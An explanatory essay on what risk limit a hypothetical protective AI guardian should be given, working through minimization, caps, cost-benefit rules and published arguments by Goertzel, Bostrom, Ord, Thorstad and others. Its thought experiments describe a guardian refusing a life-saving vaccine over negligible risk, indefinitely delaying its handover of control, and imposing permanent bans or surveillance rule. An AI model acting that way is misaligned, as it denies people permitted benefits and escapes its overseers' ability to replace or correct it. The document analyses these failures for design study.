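# How much existential risk a protective AI guardian should tolerate

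## Why a protective AI needs a limit on caution

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Commonly cited threats include nuclear war, engineered pandemics, extreme climate change, advanced AI, and natural events such as asteroid strikes and supervolcanoes. One proposed defence is a guardian, an AI with the power and the mandate to hold back activities that endanger humanity. Its designers would have to decide how much risk it should allow. A guardian that allowed too much would fail to protect humanity, but one that allowed none would forbid almost every new technology, because almost none can be guaranteed safe.

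### The AI Nanny

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, sketched a guardian of this kind. He worried about the Singularity, the hypothetical point at which machines far more intelligent than people take over invention and people can no longer predict or control change. He suggested first building a less ambitious machine to keep order while people worked out what sort of Singularity they wanted.

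The Nanny's intelligence would be "somewhat above the human level", by which Goertzel means perhaps as far above ours as ours is above that of apes. It would have access to surveillance systems across the world, and it would control a huge force of robots, plus robot factories, self-driving cars, and home and building automation systems. Its designers would give it the goals of helping to abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity of things like food, water and housing, and of preventing people from developing technologies that threatened its ability to do the rest of its job. It would have strong inhibitions against rewriting its own goals, against rapidly changing its own intelligence, and against doing anything that a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew about it beforehand. It would listen to thoughtful people who believed it had misread its instructions. Within 200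 years, a number Goertzel admits he picked for convenience, it would hand control of the world to a more intelligent AI.

Goertzel argues from four empirical premises and a value judgement. The premises are that nobody can, in practice, halt technological progress; that progress lets small groups do more and more damage with less and less skill and money; that people are losing the ability to monitor it all; and that a Nanny is much easier to build than a superintelligence that would predictably treat us well. The value judgement is that a permanent or very long restraint on new technology would be undesirable. *Should humanity build a global AI nanny to delay the singularity* (Goertzel, 2012), the journal version of the proposal, covers both a Nanny that delays the Singularity until people understand it better and one that prevents it forever.

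Critics dispute the premise about difficulty. LessWrong's *Nanny AI* reports an argument by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon that programming a safe Nanny would mean solving most, if not all, of the problems of "Friendly AI", a superintelligence with reliably benign goals. Goertzel had already rejected a stronger version of this complaint, arguing that the hardest part of Friendly AI is keeping a system's goals intact while it radically rewrites itself, which a Nanny wouldn't do. Whoever is right, the designers would get few second chances, because a machine with a strong inhibition against changing its goals would also keep a badly chosen risk limit. Goertzel imagines a critic asking what happens if somebody spots a fatal flaw shortly after the machine starts up, and his whole reply is "Oops." The duty to hear people out gives some protection, but Goertzel concedes that the Nanny could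 misread that duty too.

The sketch also contains no risk limit. Goertzel wants the Nanny to stop dangerous technologies but doesn't settle how probable a threat has to be. He also wants it to abolish disease, which takes a great deal of biology, and some of the same biology could produce a pathogen that kills billions. Should a virology laboratory stay open if it has a one in a thousand chance of causing such a disaster, or one in a billion? Goertzel was describing a general class of systems, not offering a specification, so this is no great fault in his article, but a working guardian would need an answer from the start.

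### What a pure minimizer would do

Suppose the designers drop the list and give the guardian a single goal, to make the probability of human extinction as low as possible. A company asks for permission to sell a new kind of vaccine. The guardian estimates that the vaccine, by some far-fetched route, would add one chance in a trillion of extinction, so it refuses. The company redesigns the vaccine and cuts the added risk to one in a quadrillion, but the guardian refuses again. It will keep refusing as long as any added risk remains, no matter how many patients the vaccine would save, because saving patients isn't part of its goal.

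Such a guardian would allow anything that lowers total existential risk. It would approve a telescope for tracking asteroids, or a vaccine that reduced the risk of a civilization-ending pandemic more than it raised the risk of some other catastrophe. But it could not accept an increase in total risk in exchange for some other benefit.

An AI that minimizes existential risk could still allow some actions, even though any action might contribute to a catastrophe. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) observes that even our most trivial actions have some chance of terrible long-run effects. Helping somebody across the road could affect which people are later born, and through them bring about a permanent totalitarian takeover a century later. But she also explains that not helping could lead to the same disaster by an equally unpredictable route. Someone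 deciding beforehand can't tell which is worse, so the risk is no reason to spend enormous resources preventing the help.

New technologies don't get the benefit of that symmetry. A laboratory that alters viruses can leak them, and a laboratory that nobody builds cannot. Where there is a describable path to disaster on one side and nothing to match it on the other, some net risk remains, and the minimizer acts on it however faint it is. (A guardian much cleverer than people would presumably also be much better at thinking up such paths.)

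The same reasoning would prevent the guardian from stepping down as Goertzel plans. Handing the world to a more intelligent AI carries some risk of extinction. If the guardian has made the world low-risk in the meantime, each day it is safer to delay the handover until the next. A guardian that only minimized existential risk would keep delaying. Goertzel's plan avoids this only because it sets a 200-year limit as a separate mandate.

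Part of the problem is that a guardian aiming only to prevent extinction would succeed completely if people survived forever with technology frozen at today's level. Existential risk is broader than extinction. Greaves's best definition of the extinction part is the premature end of "Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life", which allows for descendants who evolve into something else or move to other planets. She also includes outcomes that are similarly bad but don't kill everyone, such as a war or pandemic after which advanced civilization never re-emerges, a permanent world dictatorship, or climate change that permanently and massively reduces the number of people the Earth can support. A permanent ban on new technology could plausibly count too.

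A guardian that minimizes existential risk has a reason not to make its bans permanent, but much less reason to keep them short. If humanity's future could last many millions of years, a pause of ten thousand years would take away only a small fraction of it. But the people who live and die during the pause would spend their whole lives under the bans.

Moral theories differ on how much the loss of future generations matters. The total view counts the welfare of everyone who will or could live, so extinction is enormously bad because it prevents all the generations that would have followed. A person-affecting view mainly counts the welfare of people who exist now or will exist anyway. Greaves says it's less clear how bad extinction is on such a view. It would certainly count the deaths of the people alive at the time, but perhaps not the absence of people who never come to exist. If it doesn't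 count that absence, a long pause that lets eight billion people die of curable diseases starts to look like a catastrophe in its own right.

### Risk per year and risk per century

Annual risk is the probability that an existential catastrophe happens in a given year, if none has happened before. Cumulative risk is the probability that one happens within a stated period. People often quote one when they need the other, which can cause large errors.

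If the annual risk is r and stays the same, humanity gets through one year with probability 1 − r, through two years with probability (1 − r) × (1 − r), and through T years with probability

S = (1 − r)^T

The cumulative risk over the period is then 1 − S. If the risk is 1% per century, the annual risk r satisfies (1 − r)^100 = 0.99, which gives r ≈ 0.0001005, or about 1 in 10,000. Conversely, an annual risk of exactly 1 in 10,000 gives S = 0.9999^100 ≈ 0.99005, so the risk per century is about 0.995%.

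Dividing by 100 would have given nearly the same answer, and this shortcut works for small risks over short periods, but it fails badly over long ones. In *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), the philosopher Toby Ord gives the example of *Homo sapiens*, which has existed for about 2,000 centuries. If the risk had been 1% in each century, adding up the risks would give a meaningless 2,000%, while the formula gives a survival probability of 0.99^2000, or roughly 1 in 540 million. Since humanity has survived, Ord infers that the natural risk per century must have been far below 1%. The inference covers only natural risks, because humanity has no comparable record of surviving nuclear weapons or engineered viruses.

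The formula describes background risk, which continues for as long as the world stays in its present condition. (If the risk changes from year to year, S is the product of each year's chance of survival.) A one-off risk q, taken in a single step such as launching a new technology, multiplies the chance of survival by 1 − q once, whatever the length of the period. So a launch with a 1% chance of catastrophe lowers humanity's chance of survival about as much as a century of background risk at 1 in 10,000 per year. But background risk keeps accumulating after that century, and if r never falls, S approaches zero over time, however small r is.

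The best-known estimate of existential risk over the next hundred years is about 1 in 6, from Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020). AI accounts for most of this, at 1 in 10. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that he reached the AI figure by combining about a 50% chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century with a 20% chance that humanity then loses control of its future as a result. He puts the risk from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30, and from climate change and nuclear war at 1 in 1,000 each. A total risk of 1 in 6 per century is about 1 in 550 per year. If the risk stayed at that level for a thousand years, humanity's chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe would be (5/6)^10, or 16%.

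In *The Precipice Revisited*, a February 2024 talk, Ord judged that of the four main components, climate risk had fallen and nuclear risk had risen, and he found no clear direction for pandemics or AI. He declined to give new numbers because the old ones were rounded, usually to the nearest factor of 10, and none had changed by that much. On a later podcast, The Generalist's *Existential risk and the future of humanity*, he still put the odds at roughly one in six.

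Others dispute both the size of such figures and the practice of giving them. *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* argues that estimates of AI risk come from no validated model or method and amount to quantified intuition. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, reports on a project in which AI systems do the forecasting; they give less than a 5% chance that AI kills about a billion people by 2050. That forecast covers a shorter period than Ord's, so the two don't directly contradict each other, but a billion deaths is much less severe than an existential catastrophe and should be more likely. As one careful person's judgement in 2020, Ord's 1 in 6 is a useful historical reference point, but a guardian couldn't treat it as a measurement.

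### Minimize, cap or price

Three kinds of rule could tell a guardian what to do about a risk, such as a technology with large benefits and a one-in-a-million chance of ending humanity.

A guardian that follows a rule to minimize risk forbids the technology unless it reduces some other existential risk by more than one in a million.

Under a cap, the designers set a maximum risk in advance, and the guardian approves anything below it. If the cap is one in 100,000, the technology passes even if its benefits are trivial. A cap has to limit the total risk over a stated period as well as the risk of each project. A thousand projects with a one-in-a-million risk each add up to a risk of about 1 in 1,000, and a million of them would leave humanity with a 37% chance of survival, even though each project complied with the limit.

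A guardian that weighs risk against benefit approves a technology when the probability of catastrophe multiplied by the loss it would cause, L, is smaller than the technology's benefit, B. The highest probability of catastrophe it will accept is therefore roughly B divided by L. This cut-off depends heavily on what L includes. On the total view, L includes every future generation, so the cut-off is close to zero and the guardian behaves much like one that minimizes risk. On a person-affecting view, L is mostly the lives of people now living, whom the technology might also save, so the cut-off can be far higher.

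There are four main answers to where a guardian's limit should lie. The philosopher Nick Bostrom put safety far above speed with the maxim "Minimize existential risk!", which the Alignment Forum's *Existential risk* page quotes. Ord would have humanity keep within a fixed budget of risk for its whole future. A person-affecting approach weighs the risk of a new technology against what it could do for people now alive, who will die of old age or disease if it comes too late. Finally, a guardian could use the numerical targets that regulators already apply to nuclear reactors and aircraft.

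## The astronomical-waste argument for putting safety before speed

Bostrom's maxim "Minimize existential risk!" is the conclusion of an argument he published in 2003 about astronomical waste, the value that humanity loses while the energy of the stars goes unused. A civilization that had spread through space could use that energy to support people. Until then, the stars keep burning and the people they could have supported never exist. In the first half of the argument, this loss is a reason to hurry.

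### What a second of delay costs

Bostrom counts the stars in the Virgo Supercluster, the large collection of galaxies that includes our own, and gets about 10^13. He supposes that an advanced civilization would build computers around them and run simulated human minds. On one estimate, the energy of a single star could power 10^42 operations per second, and a human brain performs about 10^17 or fewer. One star could therefore support 10^25 minds at a time, and the supercluster 10^38. If a life lasts about a century, each century of delay costs 10^38 lives. A century has about 3 billion seconds, so Bostrom puts the loss at about 10^29 lives per second. (The division really gives 3 × 10^28, but a factor of three makes no difference to anything that follows.)

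Readers who doubt that a simulated mind would be a person can use his second estimate, which assumes ordinary biological humans. If 10^10 of them could live around an average star, the supercluster could hold 10^23. The loss is still more than ten trillion (10^13) lives per second.

These people never exist, so the loss counts only on a view that cares about people who could exist, such as the total view. Bostrom says that one needn't be a utilitarian to accept it, as long as one adds up the value of different lives and gives a life the same weight whenever it takes place.

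He thinks the argument still holds with some discounting of the future, but it doesn't hold with much. Suppose a guardian discounts by 1% a year, so that a good thing next year counts 1% less than the same thing now. The whole future is then worth about as much as 100 years at full weight, and a year's delay loses about 1% of it. Such a guardian could accept a 1% chance of extinction to bring the future forward by one year. Most of what follows depends on the guardian not discounting in this way.

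### Why the argument favours safety

Delaying the settlement of space would waste an enormous amount in absolute terms, but only a tiny share of what is available. Galaxies last for billions of years, and people's decisions might speed up or slow down settlement by years or decades. Extinction, however, would lose the whole future. Bostrom concludes that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years.

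He doesn't show the arithmetic, but it is short. Let the future be worth V in total, spread evenly over T years. A delay of D years loses a fraction D/T of that value. Lowering existential risk by Δ gains Δ × V. The loss and the gain are equal when

D = Δ × T

If T is 1 billion years and Δ is 0.01, then D is 10 million years. Galaxies last for several billion years, so the true figure is higher. Strictly, a delay makes no difference if humanity goes extinct anyway, so we should also divide D by the chance of survival. With Ord's risk estimate of 1 in 6, D rises from 10 million to 12 million years.

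A guardian can use the same equation to work out how much risk it can accept in exchange for speed. Setting D to one year gives Δ = 1/T, or 1 in a billion, which is the largest one-off risk that arriving a year earlier could justify. Arriving a decade earlier could justify a risk of up to 1 in 100 million, and arriving a century earlier up to 1 in 10 million.

Even these limits are too generous for most technologies, because they assume that "arriving earlier" moves all of humanity's later history forward. A malaria vaccine might save hundreds of thousands of people a year without speeding up the settlement of the galaxy. On Bostrom's numbers, saving those lives would be worth less than avoiding a billionth of a second of delay in that settlement. A guardian that took this arithmetic literally would refuse the vaccine over almost any added risk of extinction.

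A guardian that followed this argument would also accept very long delays. Goertzel's Nanny would hold back dangerous technology for up to 200 years. By this calculation, a 200-year delay loses 200 parts in a billion of the future's potential value, so it is worthwhile if it lowers existential risk by more than 1 in 5 million.

*The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) gives an independent check from cosmology. It calculates how much of the universe anything that leaves Earth today could ever reach. That region is a sphere with a radius of 16.5 billion light years, containing about 20 billion galaxies. Because the expansion of space is accelerating, about three galaxies at the edge pass out of reach every year, or 1 part in 5 billion of the total. A delay of a million years would lose 0.02% of the reachable galaxies, a delay of 50 million years would lose 1%, and a delay of a billion years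 would lose about 20%.

On Ord's figures, avoiding a percentage point of risk is worth 50 million years of delay, so arriving a year earlier justifies a risk of only 1 in 5 billion. This is five times stricter than the limit above, but the two estimates measure different losses. Bostrom counts stars that burn unused, and Ord counts galaxies that recede out of reach. Adding the two losses together gives a limit of about 1.2 in a billion, which is the same order of magnitude. The proportions are nearly the same for spacecraft travelling at 2% of the speed of light or faster.

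Ord warns that his figures assume the standard cosmological model, in which the universe's expansion keeps accelerating, and that some evidence casts doubt on this model. But a guardian wouldn't need much precision. In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) had already used the figure of 1 part in 5 billion to argue against a "grand strategy of haste", and that conclusion would hold even if the figure were off by a factor of a thousand.

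### Maxipok

Ten years later, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) restated his maxim as the maxipok rule: maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe.

He supports the rule with an estimate that doesn't depend on space travel. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can support a billion people at a time, there is room for 10^16 more lives of normal length. Lowering existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point, or 10^-8, then saves 100 million lives on average. Under his larger estimates for a civilization spread through space, far smaller reductions in risk would outweigh saving a billion people.

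Maxipok compares the probabilities of outcomes, while maximin selects the action with the best worst case. Humanity can't remove every existential risk, because some physical process that began in a distant galaxy could destroy the Earth tomorrow. The worst case is therefore extinction whatever anyone does, and Bostrom points out that maximin implies people should start partying as if there were no tomorrow. Maxipok still gives a reason to prefer a 1% risk to a 2% risk.

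Under Bostrom's broad definition of existential catastrophe, a guardian could cause one by being too cautious. Besides extinction, he lists permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, roughly the highest level of productivity and control over nature that anyone could achieve. (His other two classes are futures in which humanity reaches maturity but makes dismal use of it, and futures that begin well but are later permanently ruined.) One of his examples of stagnation is a stable global regime that blocks further technological change. He adds that such a regime could make its overthrow impossible by using surveillance everywhere and chemically manipulating people's brains.

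A guardian that banned new technology for ever would be that regime. On Bostrom's definition, it would cause an existential catastrophe itself.

By Bostrom's estimates, almost all of humanity's possible future depends on advanced technology. His lower estimate for biological humans in the reachable universe is 10^34 years of life, while a billion people living on Earth for a billion years would have 10^18. A humanity that stayed on Earth would therefore realize about a ten-quadrillionth of its potential, however contented it was. It might also die out when the slowly brightening Sun made Earth uninhabitable. Bostrom compares the present to a rocket in mid-air. The crew could save fuel by hovering, but they would crash when it ran out. Their best chance is to burn more fuel and reach space.

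This changes what a guardian should do about a dangerous field of research. Suppose that some branch of biology has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing extinction, and that humanity can't reach technological maturity without it. A guardian that looked only at extinction would ban it. But if there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance that nobody ever lifts the ban, the ban replaces one existential risk with another ten times as large, so a guardian following maxipok would allow the research. Bostrom similarly argues that a world government with enough coordination to monitor everybody on Earth would create very significant existential risks of its own, at least without adequate safeguards.

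A long ban that lowered existential risk and was certain to end would still comply with maxipok. Even a million-year ban would lose only 0.1% of the future at Bostrom's rate and 0.02% at Ord's.

### Permanent losses that fall short of catastrophe

Maxipok treats outcomes as either OK or not OK. In *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), published by the research organisation Forethought, Will MacAskill and Guive Assadi argue that this leaves out too much. They accept that effects on the distant future matter most in the most important decisions, but deny that preventing catastrophe is the only way to improve that future.

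One of their examples is very close to a guardian. Small terrorist groups have gained weapons that could kill everyone on Earth. If the world's governments form a strong world government, the risk of extinction this century falls from 1% to 0%. But the new government is more authoritarian and reduces cultural and moral diversity, and the change is permanent, so that civilization is 5% less valuable at all future times. If a future without it would be worth 100 on average, given survival, the expected values are

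without the government: 0.99 × 100 = 99

with the government: 1.00 × 95 = 95

Anyone following maxipok would form the government, because that gives the higher chance of an OK outcome. But doing so lowers expected value by 4 points.

MacAskill and Assadi split the value of any action into "existential impact", from changing the probability of catastrophe, and "trajectory impact", from changing how good the future is if there is no catastrophe. Here the existential impact is +1 and the trajectory impact is −5. Whether the government is worth having depends on how dangerous the world was to begin with. If it removed Ord's entire risk of 1 in 6 and reduced the future's value by the same 5%, the expected value would be 95 with the government and about 83 without it, so it would be well worth having. It breaks even if the risk it removes is 5%.

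The same arithmetic can justify taking much larger risks for some technologies. If an invention would make the entire future 5% better, and humanity could get that benefit no other way, then a guardian on the total view could accept a one-off risk of nearly 5% for it. That is almost 50 million times the risk it could accept for arriving a year earlier. Such inventions must be rare, because somebody could later build most of what a guardian refuses today, and then the only loss is the delay. But choices about political institutions, or about who owns the resources of space, could well be permanent.

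Maxipok would still be a good guide if nearly all futures were either close to worthless or close to the best possible. Bostrom has defended something like this assumption, which MacAskill and Assadi call Dichotomy, on the grounds that many sufficiently good civilizations would gradually find their way to the best track. As a counterexample, MacAskill and Assadi imagine an immortal dictator of the whole world who might work out what is morally best and not care, or might avoid finding out so that he never had to change his mind. They also expect that different groups could divide up the resources of space. If some groups used their share well and others wasted it, the total value could fall anywhere between nothing and the maximum. A small shift of resources towards the better groups would then be valuable even if it prevented no catastrophe.

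Another defence of Dichotomy is that value has an upper limit, and that any decent civilization would come close to it. A society of a hundred billion wonderfully happy people intuitively seems to have much of the value that any future could have. MacAskill and Assadi reply that badness has no such limit, because a hell ten times as large seems about ten times as bad. Bad futures would then differ greatly in value, and making them less bad could matter as much as preventing extinction.

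Forethought's summary *Against Maxipok* mentions that people could lock in power distributions, values and institutions during the coming century. A guardian would control all three.

In the Effective Altruism Forum's discussion of *Against Maxipok*, a commenter objected that the article conflates a strong claim, that reducing existential risk is always the best aim, with a heuristic that can be useful even if that claim is false. The objection is fair to Bostrom, who called maxipok a rule of thumb and denied that it was absolutely valid. It is less help to someone designing a guardian, because a philanthropist choosing between charities can ignore a heuristic when it gives a foolish answer, whereas a machine with maxipok as its fixed goal would act on that answer and form the world government.

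### If the danger never passes

The argument so far assumes that if humanity avoids catastrophe now, it can expect to survive for billions of years. The philosopher David Thorstad considers what happens if each later century is as dangerous as this one. His paper *High risk, low reward* uses what he calls the Simple Model. He credited the model to Ord and Thomas Adamczewski in an earlier version of the paper, *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022).

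The model has three assumptions. Every century of human existence has the same value v, every century carries the same existential risk r, and every existential catastrophe is an extinction, so that nothing of value comes afterwards. The chance of surviving i centuries is (1 − r)^i, so the expected value of the future is

v × [(1 − r) + (1 − r)^2 + (1 − r)^3 + ...] = v(1 − r)/r

If r is 20%, the whole future is worth only four centuries. If r is 0.1%, it is worth 999.

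Suppose somebody reduces this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leaves the risk in later centuries unchanged. This adds f × r to the chance of getting through the century. Getting through is worth v/r, counting the century itself and everything expected after it. The benefit is the product of the two, which is f × v because r cancels out.

So even removing all of this century's risk would be worth no more than one century of human life, which is a lot but not astronomical. Reducing the risk by a trillionth would be worth a trillionth of a century, and Thorstad suggests that lifting several people out of poverty might do more good.

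In the Simple Model, higher existential risk does not make reducing it more valuable, though people who think the risk is high usually take this as a reason to spend more on reducing it. Halving this century's risk is worth the same whether it starts at 20% or 2%. Cutting it by one percentage point is worth less when the risk is high. A cut from 20% to 19% is worth a twentieth of a century, and a cut from 2% to 1% is worth half a century. This is because humanity, if it survives this century in the riskier world, will probably not survive the next few.

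Thorstad checks whether more generous assumptions would still yield astronomical figures. If the value of each century grows in proportion to the number of centuries that have passed, a 10% cut in a 20% risk is worth half of the present century. If value grows with the square of that number, the cut is worth four and a half times the present century. Cutting the risk by 10% in every century is worth five-ninths of a century. With growth in the square of time, a 10% cut can be worth nearly 50,000 centuries, but only if the risk is already as low as 0.2% per century.

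In the model, if the annual existential risk under a guardian is 1 in 10,000, the expected future is about 10,000 years long. With T = 10,000 in the earlier equation, reducing risk by one percentage point is worth 100 years of delay, compared with 10 million years in Bostrom's estimate.

### How much permanent risk a permanent gain can justify

The Simple Model also gives a rule for technologies that make life better for good but leave the world slightly more dangerous for good. A cheap machine for making vaccines at home might be one, if it could also make pathogens. Let each year have value v and let the annual risk be r, so that the expected future is worth about v/r. The technology raises the value of every year by a fraction g, and it raises the annual risk by d. It is worth having if

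v(1 + g)/(r + d) > v/r

Multiplying out gives r + gr > r + d, and therefore

d < g × r

If the technology makes every year 10% better and the existing annual risk is 1 in 10,000, the guardian can accept a rise in annual risk of just under 1 in 100,000. A rise of exactly 1 in 100,000 would shorten the expected future from 10,000 years to about 9,090, but each year would be 10% better, so the total value would stay the same. The gain has to be in how well life goes, which is harder to achieve than a gain in income. Thorstad remarks that someone a million times richer than him need not be a million times better off.

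The rule permits more added risk when the world is already more dangerous. If the annual risk is about 1 in 550, equivalent to Ord's estimate of 1 in 6 per century, the same 10% gain justifies an extra 1 in 5,500 a year. If the annual risk is 1 in a million, it justifies an extra 1 in 10 million. Although a humanity that will probably die soon has less to lose, this is an odd way for a protector to behave.

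The rule gives odder results when it is used repeatedly, because each approval raises the annual risk, r, and a higher r raises the next allowance. Suppose a guardian starts at 1 in 10,000 and approves fifty technologies, each of which makes life 10% better and uses up its full allowance. Life is then 117 times as good, and the annual risk is about 1 in 85. The guardian calculates no loss at any stage, but the expected future has shrunk from 10,000 years to 85. Someone who accepts the total view without reservation must consider this an even trade. Most people would probably want the guardian to stop well before then, which is a reason to cap the total risk as well as test each technology.

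A guardian that was unsure of r should stay close to the strict end. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, notes that the economist Nicholas Stern's review of climate change used an annual extinction risk of 0.1%, and that another economist, Yew-Kwang Ng, thought this at least ten times too high. Suppose the two are equally credible and Ng's figure is 0.01%. The guardian should then average the expected lengths of the future, which are 1,000 years on Stern's figure and 10,000 on Ng's. The average is 5,500 years, which corresponds to an annual risk of about 0.018%, whereas averaging the risks themselves would give 0.055%. For a 10% gain, the permissible rise in annual risk is about 1.1 in 100,000, barely more than if Ng were certainly right, because most of what the guardian could lose lies in the possibility that the world is fairly safe.

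### Whether the danger could pass

People who think existential risk is high now but believe in a vast future usually expect the risk to fall. The astronomer Carl Sagan wrote of a "time of perils", in which a civilization has gained the power to destroy itself but hasn't yet learned to control that power. A civilization that survives this period may be safe for a very long time. Bostrom argues that once people have self-sustaining colonies in space, no disaster confined to one planet can kill everybody. He adds that a technologically mature civilization would have fewer dangerous inventions left to make and would have superintelligent advice.

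Thorstad agrees that a time of perils could restore the astronomical value of reducing risk, if it is short and the risk afterwards is very low. He works out what a 10% cut in this century's risk would be worth if the risk is 20% per century during the dangerous period and then falls. The results, in units of one century's value, include these:

| Length of dangerous period | Later risk 1% per century | Later risk 0.1% | Later risk 0.01% |
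|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 1.6 | 16 | 160 |
| 10 centuries | 0.4 | 2.8 | 26.9 |
| 50 centuries | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

He compares two people who each have a 20% chance of dying every day. The first is in danger only for a weekend and has a 64% chance of surviving, so they should spend heavily on protection. The second is in danger for a year and will almost certainly die whatever precautions they take, so they would do better to enjoy the time they have left.

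Thorstad finds the arguments for a short dangerous period unconvincing. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser, but Thorstad says they give few details of how this would happen or why it would cut risk so sharply. He considers greater unity between countries as an example. If a country with 5% of the world's people began to care about all of humanity, it would have twenty times as many people to protect. For China and India, which each have over 15%, the increase would be less than sevenfold. He thinks this improvement is real but orders of magnitude too small. He also doubts the economic argument that societies buy more safety as they grow richer.

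He answers that space colonies mainly protect against natural disasters. Ord puts natural existential risk at only 1 in 10,000 over the next century, compared with 1 in 6 for total existential risk. A group able to kill everyone on Earth with a pathogen could probably get it to Mars too. Colonies around distant stars would be harder to reach, but humanity won't have those for many millennia, and the dangerous period would have lasted too long by then.

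These are good reasons to doubt that safety is on its way, but even a doubtful possibility can make up most of an expected value. At a probability of only 1%, the most favourable entry in the table, 160 centuries, contributes 1.6 centuries, which is sixteen times what the Simple Model gives for the same cut in risk. If the later risk were so low that humanity could expect a billion years, that 1% would contribute about 1,600 centuries.

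The blogger Bentham's Bulldog pushes this much further in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*. He accepts that continuing danger might make risk reduction about 100 times less valuable, then gives a 0.01% chance to Bostrom's figure of 10^52 future lives. That still leaves 10^48 expected lives, so reducing the risk of extinction by 1 in 10^20 would create 10^28 of them. The result depends heavily on the probability given to the largest future, and nobody has a good way to tell 0.01% from something a trillion times smaller. *Extinction risk and longtermism* makes a more modest claim that is easier to accept, quoting the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it would be overconfident to give either a very high or a very low probability to humanity surviving for a billion years.

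In a footnote to *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad mentions that AI might end the time of perils by putting civilization under the control of a single entity able to manage existential risks, but he doesn't examine this possibility because he says it raises questions too difficult to settle in one paper. A guardian is such an entity. If it brought the annual risk down to 1 in 100 million, humanity could expect another 100 million years. A permanent 10% improvement in life would then justify an extra annual risk of only 1 in a billion, so a guardian that counted every future generation would have to tolerate less added risk as it made the world safer.

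## A risk budget for humanity's whole future

Bostrom weighs one risk against one delay, and the rule from Thorstad's model applies to one technology at a time, so neither limits the total risk. Ord proposes such a limit in *The Precipice*. He wants humanity to set a "strict risk budget" over its entire future and to divide it carefully among the generations, because later generations cannot restore any part that earlier ones use.

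Ord calls his goal existential security, "a place where existential risk is low and stays low". To reach it, people have to get out of immediate danger and build lasting safeguards, such as institutions that deal with new risks as soon as they appear. In Ord's plan, humanity should do this first, then think at length about what sort of future it wants, and then achieve it.

He doesn't ask for zero risk. He says that would be an impossible target, and that trying to hit it might well be counterproductive. (The guardian that refuses a vaccine over one chance in a quadrillion is an example of how.)

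### Why the risk has to keep falling

Suppose humanity gets existential risk down to 1% per century and holds it there. Ord calls this an excellent start, but on average humanity would last only another 100 centuries, which is 5% of the time *Homo sapiens* has already survived. A 10% budget would run out in a little over ten centuries.

Now suppose the risk starts at 1% and falls by a tenth each century, to 0.9%, then 0.81%, and so on. The chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe is

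0.99 × 0.991 × 0.9919 × ... ≈ 90.46%

however many centuries pass. The risks 1% + 0.9% + 0.81% + ... add up to 1%/0.1, or 10%, and never more. Each century spends a tenth of whatever remains in the budget, so the budget shrinks but never reaches zero. More than half of it goes in the first seven centuries. After 100 centuries, the guardian could allow a risk of only about 1 in 4 million per century.

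Even if the risk falls forever, it may fall too slowly to prevent an eventual catastrophe. If it were 1% in the first century, half of 1% in the second, a third of 1% in the third and so on, the sum would have no upper limit, so catastrophe would be certain in the end. Humanity would still have about an 85% chance of avoiding it for the first billion years.

Ord thinks a steady decline in risk may be easier to achieve than it sounds. Some work lowers the risk in many centuries at once, such as founding an institution to manage existential risks or understanding them better. People may also run out of dangerous new inventions to make.

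The example starts with a world already much safer than ours. Ord's own estimate of existential risk over the next hundred years is 1 in 6, which exceeds the entire 10% budget.

### How the horizon changes the number

A guardian that reviews projects every year might prefer a constant annual limit. For a small annual risk r, the chance S of surviving T years is very close to e^(−rT), so

r = −ln(S)/T

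The table gives the largest constant annual risk for three horizons and three chances of survival. For a 90% chance of survival, this limit is −ln(0.9), or 0.105, divided by the number of years.

| Period to survive | 50% chance | 90% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 years | 1 in 14,000 | 1 in 95,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| 1 million years | 1 in 1.4 million | 1 in 9.5 million | 1 in 100 million |
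| 1 billion years | 1 in 1.4 billion | 1 in 9.5 billion | 1 in 100 billion |

For a 90% chance of surviving ten thousand, a million or a billion years, the annual risk can be at most about 10^-5, 10^-7 or 10^-10, respectively. Extending the time span from ten thousand years to a billion lowers the limit by a factor of 100,000, while raising the target from a 50% to a 99% chance of survival lowers it by a factor of only about 70.

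Natural disasters use up some of the budget even without any risk from technology. Ord estimates natural risk at 1 in 10,000 per century, which comes to 1% over 10,000 years, well within a budget of 10%. Over a million years, natural disasters alone would leave humanity with a 37% chance of survival. A guardian with a million-year horizon could therefore meet its limit only by reducing natural risk, for instance by deflecting asteroids.

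The designers can't avoid this problem by choosing a short horizon and renewing it. If the guardian got a new 10% risk budget every 10,000 years, it would use up a hundred budgets in a million years. Humanity's chance of surviving that long would be 0.9^100, or about 1 in 38,000.

Ord's 90% comes from an illustration, and he doesn't offer 10% as the right size for the budget. In *Obligations to future generations and acceptable risks of human extinction*, Tonn (2009) tried to derive a figure from three obligations: to be fair to future generations, to let humanity complete its unfinished business, and to keep its options open. All three gave acceptable risks at or below 10^-20. Ord's figure for natural risk per century is 10^16 times larger than that limit, so a guardian that adopted Tonn's standard would behave almost exactly like one that minimized risk.

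### Whether one constant rate is the right description

Long horizons also pose a problem for Bostrom's estimate that lowering existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point, or 10^-8, would be worth 100 million lives. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, points out that this holds only if 10^-8 is a cut in cumulative risk over the whole billion years. Such a cut is hard to achieve. For even a 10^-8 chance of surviving those ten million centuries at a constant risk, humanity would have to reduce the risk to about 1.8 in a million per century (Thorstad prints 1.6). Many of the people who worry most about existential risk put it at 15 to 20% this century, about 100,000 times higher.

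Reducing the risk per century by a further factor of 175 would raise the chance of surviving a billion years from one in a hundred million to 90%. Over long periods, survival stays nearly impossible until that risk is extremely low, then quite suddenly becomes likely.

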